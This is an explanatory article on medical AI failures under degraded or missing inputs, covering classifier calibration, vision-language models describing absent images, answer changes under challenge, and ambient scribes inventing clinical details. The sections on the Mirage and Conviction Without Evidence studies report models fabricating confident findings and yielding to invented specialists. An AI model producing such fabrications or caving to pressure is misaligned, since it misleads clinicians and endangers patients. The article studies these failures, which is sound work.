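*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class gets the highest score as inputs move far from the training data. The proof doesn't cover a slightly blurred scan, which isn't far from that data. For such scans, developers would need examples that people have marked as ungradable.

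### Far from the training data

Without an extra class, confidence can rise as inputs become stranger. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw scores change along straight lines. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the gap between the raw scores grows with distance. A gap of 1 gives 73% confidence, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

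Hein and colleagues point out that rejecting low-confidence answers won't catch these inputs, because the classifier gives them high confidence scores. They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, since pixel values have a maximum and can't be scaled up indefinitely.

Experiments with more ordinary changes to inputs often show the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight image and text datasets, with changes such as added noise or a switch from photographs to sketches. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions usually drifted towards what a network would predict without any information from the input. For a classifier, that is the mix of labels in the training data. The features of unfamiliar inputs matched the network's weights less well, so the signal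 shrank from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominated the raw scores. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network, and they can't yet predict when the pattern will hold.

A degraded image can push a network's output toward the average of its training labels. This drift is cautious when the labels are spread over many answers, as they typically are, but in medical screening most images often share one label. If 3% of the training images show a disease, a network that ignores its input should answer "no disease" with 97% confidence. A blurred scan that pushes the network back to this average therefore gets a confident negative result.

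Kang and colleagues also trained networks with an option to abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. With two equally common answers, a blind guess loses 1.5 points on average, so a network should abstain when its input is unreadable. In the screening example, however, blindly guessing "no disease" earns 0.85 points on average. Abstaining is better than that guess only if the penalty for a missed disease is more than about 32 points.

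### Fractures hidden and fractures invented

Defects can also change a score by altering the features themselves. Blur spreads a thin fracture line over neighbouring pixels until it is too faint for the network to detect. A smear that looks like a clot can activate the same features as a real clot. The network receives only pixel values, which don't show whether a pattern came from the patient or the scanner.

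*Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* (Lin, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects on a program that looks for fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The researchers made 43 altered versions of a set of 640 X-rays from a Taiwanese hospital system. The table shows some of the results, with error counts calculated from the study's accuracy, precision and recall.

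| Change to the images | Accuracy | Fractures missed (of 295) | False alarms (of 345 normal images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| Slight blur | 90.3% | 29 | 33 |
| Strongest blur | 72.0% | 47 | 132 |
| Whole X-ray shrunk to 400 pixels wide | 71.9% | 25 | 155 |
| Strongest grey noise | 77.3% | 35 | 110 |
| Heaviest JPEG compression | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |
| Strongest contrast enhancement | 77.0% | 136 | 11 |
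| Different conversion of pixel values | 91.9% | 26 | 26 |

Blur and low resolution did the most damage among the ordinary defects. Small errors in cropping the bone had little effect. Accuracy was 90.2% when the edges of the crop moved by 5%, and dropped to 86.4% with shifts of up to 20%, probably because part of the bone fell outside the picture.

Blur mostly caused false alarms rather than missed fractures. A drift in scores towards the training average doesn't explain this, because only about 22% of the images in the final round of training showed a fracture. Lin, Yoon and colleagues suggest that blur removes the edges and textures the network relies on, but this doesn't explain why most of the errors were false alarms.

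CLAHE, a contrast enhancement method, helps people read X-rays by strengthening local contrast. At its strongest setting, however, the program missed 46% of the fractures, compared with 9% on the unaltered images. A doctor might find the enhanced X-ray clearer than the original and have no reason to suspect that the enhancement had made the program more likely to miss a fracture.

General image-quality scores only roughly matched these effects. Moderately blurred images still scored 0.98 on SSIM, the similarity measure described earlier, but false alarms rose from 25 to 74. Shrinking the X-rays to 1,400 pixels wide lowered SSIM further, to 0.88, but reduced accuracy by only about 3 points.

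The study tested one network on images from one hospital system and didn't include motion blur. It measured how often the labels were right, but not whether the scores fell along with accuracy.

### Calibration on clean images and poor ones

Researchers who do compare confidence with accuracy often use the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps:

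$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(S_b) - \mathrm{conf}(S_b)\bigr|$$

Here *S_b* is the set of predictions in bin *b*, and *N* is the total number of predictions. If a classifier gives every answer 95% confidence and gets 95% of them right, its ECE is 0. If blur lowers its accuracy to 80% while its confidence stays at 95%, its ECE rises to 0.15. *DVM-SLC* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.037 for a skin-lesion classifier before any correction. It also warns that good classification results alone don't show how a model will behave on degraded images.

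A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by one number. Dividing 4 and 1 by 2 gives 2 and 0.5, which lowers the confidence from 95% to 82% without changing the answer. Developers choose the number so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of test images. If those images are all clean, the number is right for clean images, but the software also applies it to blurred scans, where the same gap between raw scores may go with many more errors.

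*CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers built on 15 image encoders, networks that convert images into features, using images that had been blurred, compressed, cropped, reduced in contrast or made noisy. On skin images, classifiers built on two of the best encoders, MedGemma and MedSigLIP, still ranked cases well, but their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 0.113 and 0.094. On retinal photographs, the ECE of a classifier built on LLaVA-Med rose by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. ECE rose much less on chest X-rays, by at most 0.038, though that figure is an average over many findings and could hide a larger change in one of them. Across all the classifiers, loss of calibration and loss of ranking ability were only moderately correlated (0.63), so a hospital can't reliably infer one from the other.

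The reliability of a classifier's scores also depends on the type of defect and the source of the images. *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* (2026) compared four methods that all classified more than 99.8% of clean images correctly. Under 12 test conditions, their relative reliability depended on the type of corruption. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) tested two ways of combining retinal classifiers on two outside image collections. One had the higher expected calibration error (ECE) on the first collection (0.083 against 0.046) but the lower ECE on the second (0.051 against 0.072).

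Developers can prepare a classifier for unfamiliar images by adding unrelated photographs of textures to the images used to correct its confidence scores. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks and tested them after changes such as a new scanner, hospital or tissue stain. For single networks, adding the textures improved calibration on the changed images but often worsened it on familiar ones. With temperature scaling, calibration probably worsens because the method applies one correction to every image, including the good ones, and the texture photographs push that correction towards lower confidence.

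### An aneurysm detector at 21 radiation doses

Most of these experiments altered finished images on a computer. In *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection*, Goelz, Laudani and colleagues (2025) instead changed the scan itself and sent the results to a commercial Aidoc product their hospital already used. They scanned a model head with three aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Two were 4 mm wide, one in the middle cerebral artery and one in the anterior communicating artery, close to bone. The third, in the basilar artery, was 2 mm wide.

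The researchers used 21 radiation doses, from 0.47 to 20.09 mGy, and two reconstruction methods: the hospital's usual iterative method and the older filtered back projection. They made three scans for each combination, 126 in total. They scanned the same head every time, so any change in the results came from the scan or the software.

| Aneurysm | Scans in which the AI marked it (of 126) | Readings in which neuroradiologists could see it (of 630) |
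|---|---|---|
| Middle cerebral, 4 mm | 117 (92.9%) | 629 (99.8%) |
| Anterior communicating, 4 mm | 94 (74.6%) | 621 (98.6%) |
| Basilar, 2 mm | 3 (2.4%) | 601 (95.4%) |

With the usual reconstruction, the software marked both 4 mm aneurysms reliably at 8 mGy and above. At most lower doses, it found the anterior communicating aneurysm in some scans and missed it in others with the same settings. With filtered back projection, this also happened at 15 and 19 mGy, although a higher dose normally gives a better image. The same product's program for detecting blocked vessels raised four false alarms at 2 and 3 mGy.

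The product has a quality gate that can reject a scan before analysis because of problems such as movement or weak contrast dye. It rejected none of the 126 scans. For nine scans, all at the two lowest doses, the software reported no aneurysm.

The five neuroradiologists could see all three aneurysms in every scan above 2 mGy. This suggests that those scans still contained the necessary information, and that the problem lay more in the model than in the input. But the comparison favoured the doctors, who only had to say whether each of three known aneurysms was visible, while the software had to find them. The doctors also saw the same head 126 times and could learn from it.

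Other factors limit how widely the results apply. The FDA had cleared the software only for aneurysms above 5 mm, although the hospital used it without a size limit under the software's European approval. The study covered one product, one scanner and one model head. Goelz and colleagues could see the product's heatmaps and reports but not its internal scores, so they couldn't tell why it missed an aneurysm.

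### What training on degraded images can fix

Developers can also include poor images in the training data. In the 2018 experiments on hazy and blurred photographs, described earlier, this worked better than cleaning the images first. Lin, Yoon and colleagues recommend this approach for fracture detection, especially with blur, grey noise and contrast enhancement, but they didn't test it.

Such training can also reduce overconfidence. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and taught the network to give every possible answer equal confidence on them. The network could still be very confident about similar images, so they developed a version that also searches near each noise image for the one that produces the highest confidence and trains on it. This lowered confidence on noise and on pictures from unrelated datasets, with little change in accuracy on the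 original task.

The benefit depends on how well the defects in the training images match those in the hospital's images. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) simulates seven types of corruption, including noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity, but real defects can combine in ways that a simulation misses. In the fracture study, accuracy was 81.7% on X-rays shrunk to 600 pixels wide but 78.1% on screenshots of the same width taken in one image viewer, perhaps because of how the viewer displayed or resized the picture.

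Even training on perfectly matched images can't recover a lesion that the scan failed to record. If 10% of patients have a disease and a blurred image contains no usable evidence either way, a well-trained network should give a 90% probability of no disease. A 50% threshold still turns that into an unqualified negative result.

The 90% may also be too high. If developers blur training images at random, the blurred copies include the same share of sick patients as the originals. If poor scans come more often from sicker patients, as at Massachusetts General, the network will underestimate those patients' risk.

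Training on blur and noise also doesn't help with missing or mistaken inputs. The network still has no information about a part of the lung that the scanner never covered, and no way to detect that a sharp image belongs to another patient.

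## How models that write findings describe degraded or missing images

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Unlike a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of answers, it can write that an image is missing or too blurred to assess. But in tests, these models often write ordinary findings instead.

### How the image and the question combine

A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, using the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next word. To make it handle images, developers usually add an encoder that cuts the image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into the format the model uses for words. The model then processes the squares and the words of the question as one sequence.

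The image is therefore only one influence on the answer, and the question is another. Bayes' rule shows how an ideal reader would combine them. For two possible answers *A* and *B*, a question *q* and an image *x*,

$$\frac{P(A \mid q, x)}{P(B \mid q, x)} = \frac{P(A \mid q)}{P(B \mid q)} \times \frac{P(x \mid A, q)}{P(x \mid B, q)}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds from the question alone. The second is how much better the image fits one answer than the other.

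A doctor who asks, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that there is a fracture. Suppose the answer to nine in ten such questions is "rib" and the answer to the rest is "collarbone". A rib fracture is then 90% likely before anyone looks at the image. A sharp X-ray that fits a broken collarbone 100 times better than a broken rib makes the collarbone 92% likely. A blurred X-ray that fits the collarbone only twice as well leaves the rib at 82%, and a missing X-ray leaves it at 90%. If the model writes only the likelier answer, it writes "rib fracture" for both the blurred X-ray and the missing one, and the reader can't tell how little the image contributed.

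Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, measure the influence of the question with a score proposed by Ben-Levi and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{PHI} = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, no image}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{null question, no image})$$

Hao and Floresca measured how much yes/no radiology questions raised the probability of the right answer when MedGemma, a medical model from Google, did not have the image. They compared each question with a null question, "What is the answer?", followed by the same options. If the real question raises the probability from 50% to 80%, the score is 0.47. The score only modestly predicted which questions MedGemma would answer correctly and confidently when it did have the image (AUC 0.68, where 0.5 is chance).

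### Findings for images that never arrived

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the image is missing altogether. The paper defines a "mirage" as a description, given without any sign of doubt, of an image the model never received. It distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model might add false details to an image it did receive.

The Phantom-0 test set has 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories that range from X-rays to birds and licence plates. Researchers sent the questions without any images to models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a mirage. Every frontier model tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time, averaged over the categories.

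The models described missing images in detail. GPT-5 reported clear lungs and a normal heart on a non-existent chest X-ray, and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. Gemini-3-Pro named the sequence type of a non-existent brain MRI and described a large stroke on the left side. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

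Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on the mirage rate. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Developers often include such instructions because they improve accuracy when there is an image. Models detected missing images more often on the companies' own chat pages than through the programming interfaces, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt raised the mirage rate there to a similar level. Hospital software could easily introduce the same error if it fills in the number of attachments from the order and the upload then fails.

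Asadi and colleagues also examined which diagnoses a model invents. They told Gemini-3-Pro that a message had one attachment, attached nothing, and asked for a description and a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five image types: skin moles, ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), brain MRIs, chest X-rays and pathology images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

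This experiment used only one model, and the prompt pushed it towards a diagnosis, so the bias may be weaker with a more neutral request. False alarms may be less dangerous than false normal findings, because a doctor who reads about a heart attack will probably look at the ECG and discover that it's missing, but has less reason to open a chest X-ray described as normal, as in GPT-5's report. If the breathless woman's CT angiogram failed to upload, the words "no pulmonary embolism" could reach her treatment plan even though no software had analysed her scan.

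### How much of a test score comes from the images

Developers usually show that a model can read medical images by reporting its score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six benchmarks with and without the images, and calculated

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

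On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. This ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

These percentages overstate how much the models get from the text, because they include lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions. If a model scores 70% with images, random guessing would score about 50% and so would have "kept" 71% of the model's accuracy.

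Asadi and colleagues give enough figures for two other benchmarks to correct for guessing. MedXpertQA-MM contains expert-level medical questions, and MicroVQA contains questions about microscope images. Each question has five options, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the two accuracies after subtracting 20 points from each.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
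|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

After the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro still get more than half of their above-chance score without the images. Gemini-3-Pro depends on the images much more, scoring higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro with them and lower without them. These figures also contradict a claim in *Mirage* that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them in every case. For Gemini-3-Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, the images added 39.9 points to a base of 37.9.

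Some of this text-only accuracy is legitimate, since a good medical student can often guess a diagnosis from the patient's history. Some comes from habits in how people write benchmark questions. To show how much these habits can raise scores, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On a held-out test set, it beat every frontier model they compared and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. Training on questions from the same benchmark gave it an advantage over the radiologists. The result shows that the questions contain enough clues for a high score, but not that larger models rely on those clues.

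GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess than when the image was missing without notice. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the notice in 23 of 30 subject categories and lower in five. Asadi and colleagues think that the model works in two different ways, and that it uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it proceeds as if an image were there. They acknowledge that they haven't tested this mechanism. The model was also told to write down its reasons when it was given the notice, so the two prompts differed in more than one respect. Still, benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered from the text alone by asking a model to guess, and this method probably misses some.

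Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This left only 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks. Many of the removed questions were probably fine, because if three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right 49% of the time. The method also distorts the scores on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. Scores can fall this low because the method keeps only questions that the model gets wrong without the image, and the model often gives the same answer with the image. The cleaned benchmarks can help rank the models used in the cleaning, as Asadi and colleagues intend, but they don't measure how well a model reads images.

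### Degraded images and a small loss of accuracy

A degraded image is a less extreme case, because it still contains some evidence. The largest test of this kind, Liu, Ning and colleagues' *MedQ-Deg* (2026), put 24,894 questions to 40 models. It used seven types of image, including CT, MRI and skin photographs, and applied 18 kinds of degradation, such as noise, movement and the streaks that appear when a CT scanner measures from too few angles. Three radiologists set a mild level, which leaves the diagnostic features intact, and a severe level, which makes diagnosis difficult but still possible.

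In Liu and colleagues' main results, accuracy was on average 3.0 points lower on degraded images than on clean ones. The average loss was 1.2 points for mild degradation and 5.8 points for severe degradation. No model lost more than 8.6 points, and the most accurate one, InternVL3-Instruct (78B), fell from 74.0% to 68.6%. Artefacts specific to medical scanners lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on average, and changes in brightness or contrast lowered it by 2.0. The paper says the models stayed confident despite "severe accuracy collapse", but the losses in its tables are much smaller than that phrase suggests.

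The radiologists removed any images that had lost the features needed for the answer, so accuracy on the rest couldn't have fallen very far. The benchmark therefore includes poor images that are still readable and excludes ungradable ones, for which a model should decline to answer.

A small drop in score is also less reassuring if the model gets much of its score from the text. Suppose a model scores 45% without images and 65% with clean ones. The images add 20 points, so if degrading them lowers the score by 6 points, the model has lost 30% of that gain. The radiologists removed questions that were trivially easy to answer from the text, but Asadi and colleagues argue that people can't spot all the clues that models use. *MedQ-Deg* took its questions from three sources, including MedXpertQA, on which GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images.

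### Whether agreement among repeated answers is confidence

Liu and colleagues measured confidence by asking each question ten times, with the model set to vary its answers. If all ten answers agree, confidence is 1. If the answers spread evenly over the options, it is 0. In between, it depends on the entropy *H* of the votes and the number of options *K*:

$$C(x) = 1 - \frac{H(x)}{\log K}$$

They then define the calibration shift as average confidence minus accuracy over a set of questions *D*:

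$$\Delta_{\text{calib}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} C(x) - \mathrm{Acc}(D)$$

A positive shift means overconfidence. Liu and colleagues report that the shift was positive for every model at every level of image quality and that it grew as quality fell. They call this the "AI Dunning-Kruger effect", after the tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves.

How much the shift grew depends on how much each model's agreement with itself changed. If a model's agreement stayed the same, its shift rose by as much as its accuracy fell, which was 3 to 9 points between clean and severely degraded images. Under the formal definition, a model shows the effect even if its agreement falls exactly as fast as its accuracy. Liu and colleagues also report that weaker models were more overconfident. Some of this follows from the formula, because if two models agree with themselves equally often, the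 less accurate one gets the larger shift.

The confidence scale is also unusual. When votes among four options split 7–3, the formula gives a confidence of 0.56. Most people would consider a model well calibrated if it was right 70% of the time in such cases, but here it would count as underconfident. The positive shifts therefore do show that the models were much more consistent than accurate.

A model can, however, answer consistently without being confident. If it answers "A" whenever it can't read an image, it will give the same answer all ten times. So will a model that bases its answer on the wording of the question, which stays the same however blurred the image is. Because all ten answers come from the same image and question, their agreement adds little evidence. The prompt also required a single letter with no explanation, so the models couldn't express doubt in words.

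The result matters mainly for developers who repeat a question and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning sign, because on poor images the answers can keep agreeing while more of them become wrong.

### Answer formats that leave no room for a warning

In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) measured how often models pointed out poor image quality. They used brain MRIs, chest X-rays and OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina) that they had damaged so badly that the images no longer supported a diagnosis. On average, the models pointed out the poor quality in 19.4% of the MRIs, 12.8% of the OCT scans and 11.5% of the X-rays. Most of the models were from 2024, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates may not apply to current products.

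The averages combine very different results. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRIs with strong noise but none of those the researchers had only rotated. A rotated scan still contains nearly all of its information, so a model that doesn't flag it has arguably done nothing wrong. Including rotated scans in the averages therefore makes the models look worse than they were on unreadable images.

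The format of the answer had a large effect. Cheng and colleagues compared an open prompt with one that allowed only a category, such as "diseased" or "normal". The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of very noisy MRIs with the open prompt and 5.1% with the restricted one. (They give the same 62.9% elsewhere for MRIs with motion, so one of the two labels may be a mistake.) The restricted prompt turns a vision-language model into something like a two-class classifier, with no way to answer "cannot tell". Short, fixed answers are convenient for software that sorts patients or fills in forms, where a person is also least likely to read a longer reply.

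Asking for open answers can also lower a model's measured sensitivity. When Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step about chest X-rays with mild motion artefacts, it found 33.1% of the diseased cases, compared with 80.9% when it could give only a category. They attribute the decline to more frequent refusals, which they counted as errors, but acknowledge that some of these refusals may have been responsible behaviour.

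A model's written reasoning can also contradict its answer. With step-by-step prompts, MedGemma's reasoning contradicted its conclusion on 20.4% of the original chest X-rays and on 42.7% of those with mild motion artefacts.

MedGemma is the best counterexample to the low flagging rates. Cheng and colleagues gave it 100 retinal photographs from ordinary clinical data that ophthalmologists had marked as ungradable, and it flagged 78% of them. But on photographs that were poor but still readable, its accuracy was 41% lower than on good ones, and its specificity fell by 77.5%, so it called many more healthy eyes diseased. A hospital that tested the model only on ungradable photographs would have missed this problem.

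### Offering "I don't know" as an answer

Developers can let a model express uncertainty within a fixed answer format by adding "I don't know" to the options. Hao and Floresca tried this with three models, and two couldn't use the option sensibly. Ovis chose "I don't know" for all 2,930 retinal photographs in one dataset, although the images were clean. LLaVA-Med almost never chose it, but its probabilities were so spread out that almost none of its answers counted as confident.

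Only MedGemma answered enough questions correctly and confidently to be used in the rest of Hao and Floresca's study. For a yes/no question, a confident answer was one that received at least about 91% of the probability. Hao and Floresca selected cases that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently from three datasets of radiology questions, retinal photographs and pictures of skin lesions. They then added noise or blur to each image in steps until it was completely black, and recorded at every step whether MedGemma was right, wrong or abstaining.

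The researchers define an "evidence boundary" as the first step of image degradation at which the share of confident, correct answers falls to the share a model could get right by always naming the most common diagnosis. In a dataset with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, that share is 50%. At the boundary, MedGemma still gave a definite answer in 16.0% to 100.0% of cases, depending on the dataset and whether the researchers added noise or blur. In the worst combination it never abstained, though many of its answers were wrong or unsure by then.

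Hao and Floresca call any definite answer at the boundary a "mirage", even if it is correct. This is much broader than Asadi and colleagues' definition, since the model does have an image. The boundary describes a group of cases, and some individual images may still be clear enough to answer from. A rate of 50% could therefore come from a model that answers when the image is clear enough and abstains when it isn't, and Hao and Floresca say that the label doesn't prove an answer is unsupported. The wide range is more useful, because it shows that a hospital that sees MedGemma abstain appropriately on noisy images of one kind can't assume that it will abstain on blurred images of another.

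MedGemma's answers beyond this point also varied. Sometimes it settled on "I don't know", sometimes it kept giving a wrong answer, and sometimes it switched back and forth as the image got worse. In some cases it returned to the right answer on a more degraded image, which suggests that its answers depended partly on luck or the wording of the question.

Hao and Floresca also recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another, just before it responded. A simple statistical classifier could predict from these numbers whether the model would answer or abstain, with an AUC of 0.895 to 0.994. This could help developers study or adjust when a model abstains. But the classifier learned to predict the model's own behaviour, so it can't show whether the model should have abstained. If MedGemma confidently answers a question about an unreadable image, a perfect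 classifier will predict that it answers.

### Challenging a doubtful answer

A doctor who distrusts a model's answer can question it. One might expect the model to keep an answer based on good visual evidence and abandon one it guessed from the text. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conviction Without Evidence* with 60 questions from the Italian state examination for doctors, each with a medical image. They gave an unnamed frontier model either the real image or a blank white one of the same size. The instructions explicitly allowed the model to abstain if it couldn't interpret the image.

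With the blank image, the model abstained on only 4 to 6 of the 60 questions, depending on the run. Its replies to 35 of the questions mentioned that the image was missing or unusable, but 29 of those replies still gave a confident answer. Software that extracts only the chosen option will discard this warning, which a doctor would see in the full reply.

The researchers then challenged every answer in one of two ways. In the first, they asked whether the model was sure and told it to reconsider, without giving a reason. In the second, they claimed that three independent specialists had all chosen the same alternative answer. The table shows how often the model changed its answer after the first challenge.

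| Challenge | With the real image | With the blank image |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Three invented specialists disagree | 94.4% | 98.1% |

Neither challenge distinguished answers based on an image from answers given without one. Under simple doubt, the model changed its answer slightly more often when it had the image, though this may be chance. When the invented specialists disagreed with it, every change was to the answer they supposedly preferred. Under pressure, the model also answered the few questions it had declined to answer with the blank image. A second model yielded to the specialists much less often, but the image again made no clear difference (34.2% with it and 36.8% without).

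Challenging the model also led it to abandon correct answers. Among the 38 questions that it had reliably answered correctly both with and without the image, Felizzi and colleagues counted 100 changed answers after ten rounds of challenges, and 99 of them replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This is partly because the questions were selected for correct answers, which left little room for improvement. But a doctor who asks "are you sure?" doesn't know whether the first answer was right, and a changed answer is little help in finding out.

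The study's main question is hard to answer from these results because those 38 questions didn't require the image. The model may have ignored the image in both conditions, which would leave a comparison between two answers based on the text. Felizzi and colleagues included all 60 questions for this reason, and the remaining questions showed no clear advantage for answers given with the real image. However, the model reliably answered only four questions correctly with the image and not without it. It abandoned all four correct answers at the first challenge, whichever challenge it got, but a much larger set of such questions is needed to establish whether answers that depend on an image are harder to overturn.

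## How gaps in histories, recordings and records become fluent text

Besides images, the breathless woman's doctor needs to know her weight, allergies and other medicines to choose a drug safely. These facts come from conversations and from her record, and AI now helps to turn both into notes and summaries. An ambient scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note for the clinician to sign. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals using Epic, an electronic record system, have adopted such tools. Other software summarizes the record for the next doctor.

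### How an inaudible answer becomes a known allergy

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a test consultation about chest pain. The clinician asked about allergies, but the patient's answer was inaudible on the recording. The scribe's draft listed an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who trusted this entry might wrongly withhold the drug.

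The table traces the answer through further steps. The recording and the draft note come from the test, and the other rows are hypothetical.

| Step | Entry about allergies | Sign of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A question, then an inaudible answer | Anyone who plays it can hear the gap |
| Transcript | The question, then a few guessed words or nothing | Little or none |
| Draft note | Aspirin allergy | None |
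| Record | Aspirin allergy, above the clinician's signature | None |
| Later summary | Known aspirin allergy | None |

Copying an entry from one note to the next makes it look better supported. Fox and colleagues cite research by Wrenn and colleagues that found 54–78% duplication between successive hospital notes. After a week in hospital, the allergy might appear in seven notes, and a doctor could take them for seven confirmations even though they all come from one inaudible answer.

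A note can also state as fact something that the consultation didn't establish. Fox and colleagues found notes that listed symptoms as absent although the clinician hadn't asked about them. In another consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that discussion as having taken place that day.

If a note has no entry for allergies, a later reader can't tell whether the patient has none, the clinician didn't ask or the software dropped the answer. In 2024, MDedge quoted Wael Salloum of the clinical AI firm Mendel as saying he had seen summaries with "no known drug allergies" for patients who had such allergies.

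### Words that nobody spoke

Speech-recognition software picks likely words for the sounds it receives, so an unclear passage can come out as an ordinary sentence. According to Techyes (2024), researchers from Cornell University, the University of Washington and elsewhere reported in June 2024 that about 1% of transcriptions by OpenAI's Whisper model contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Futurism reports that the team judged nearly 40% of these additions harmful or concerning.

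One transcription contained a non-existent drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics". Software developers told reporters that invented text tended to appear amid pauses, background sounds or music (Fortune, 2024). Patients create such pauses when they hesitate before answering.

Whisper also produced different invented text when the researchers ran it again on the same file. Software could find some of these inventions by transcribing each recording twice and marking the differences, but it would miss any word that Whisper transcribed incorrectly in the same way both times.

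More than 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla at the time. The 1% rate doesn't apply directly to that tool, because Nabla said it had improved the model to account for Whisper's known limits. It also doesn't describe products from 2026.

A siren that drowns out a spoken dose creates input uncertainty, so someone has to ask for the dose again. Trouble with an accent that was rare in the training recordings is model uncertainty, which more recordings of that accent could reduce. It is unclear how many errors in finished notes begin as transcription errors, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* calls for research on that link.

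### Inventions and omissions in draft notes

A transcript should contain everything people said. The review *For the record* points out that whoever writes a note must instead judge what is relevant and what they can safely leave out.

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Most of the consultations came from two public collections, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. They used AI models to identify 13,678 possible errors and rank 5,898 of them as important enough to review. They then used two models to try to refute each of those 5,898, and a third to settle disagreements. The remaining 618 errors affected 177 notes (31.3%).

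One clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. Two of the AI scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. Where a patient's name was inaudible, one note put "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand, in its place. The scribes had no access to patient records, which might have supplied names and dates in a hospital. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%.

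Errors appeared in 21.3% of notes from the product that received written transcripts, and in 40.4% and 42.3% of notes from the two that received audio. Transcription errors may explain part of the gap, but the products differ in other ways too.

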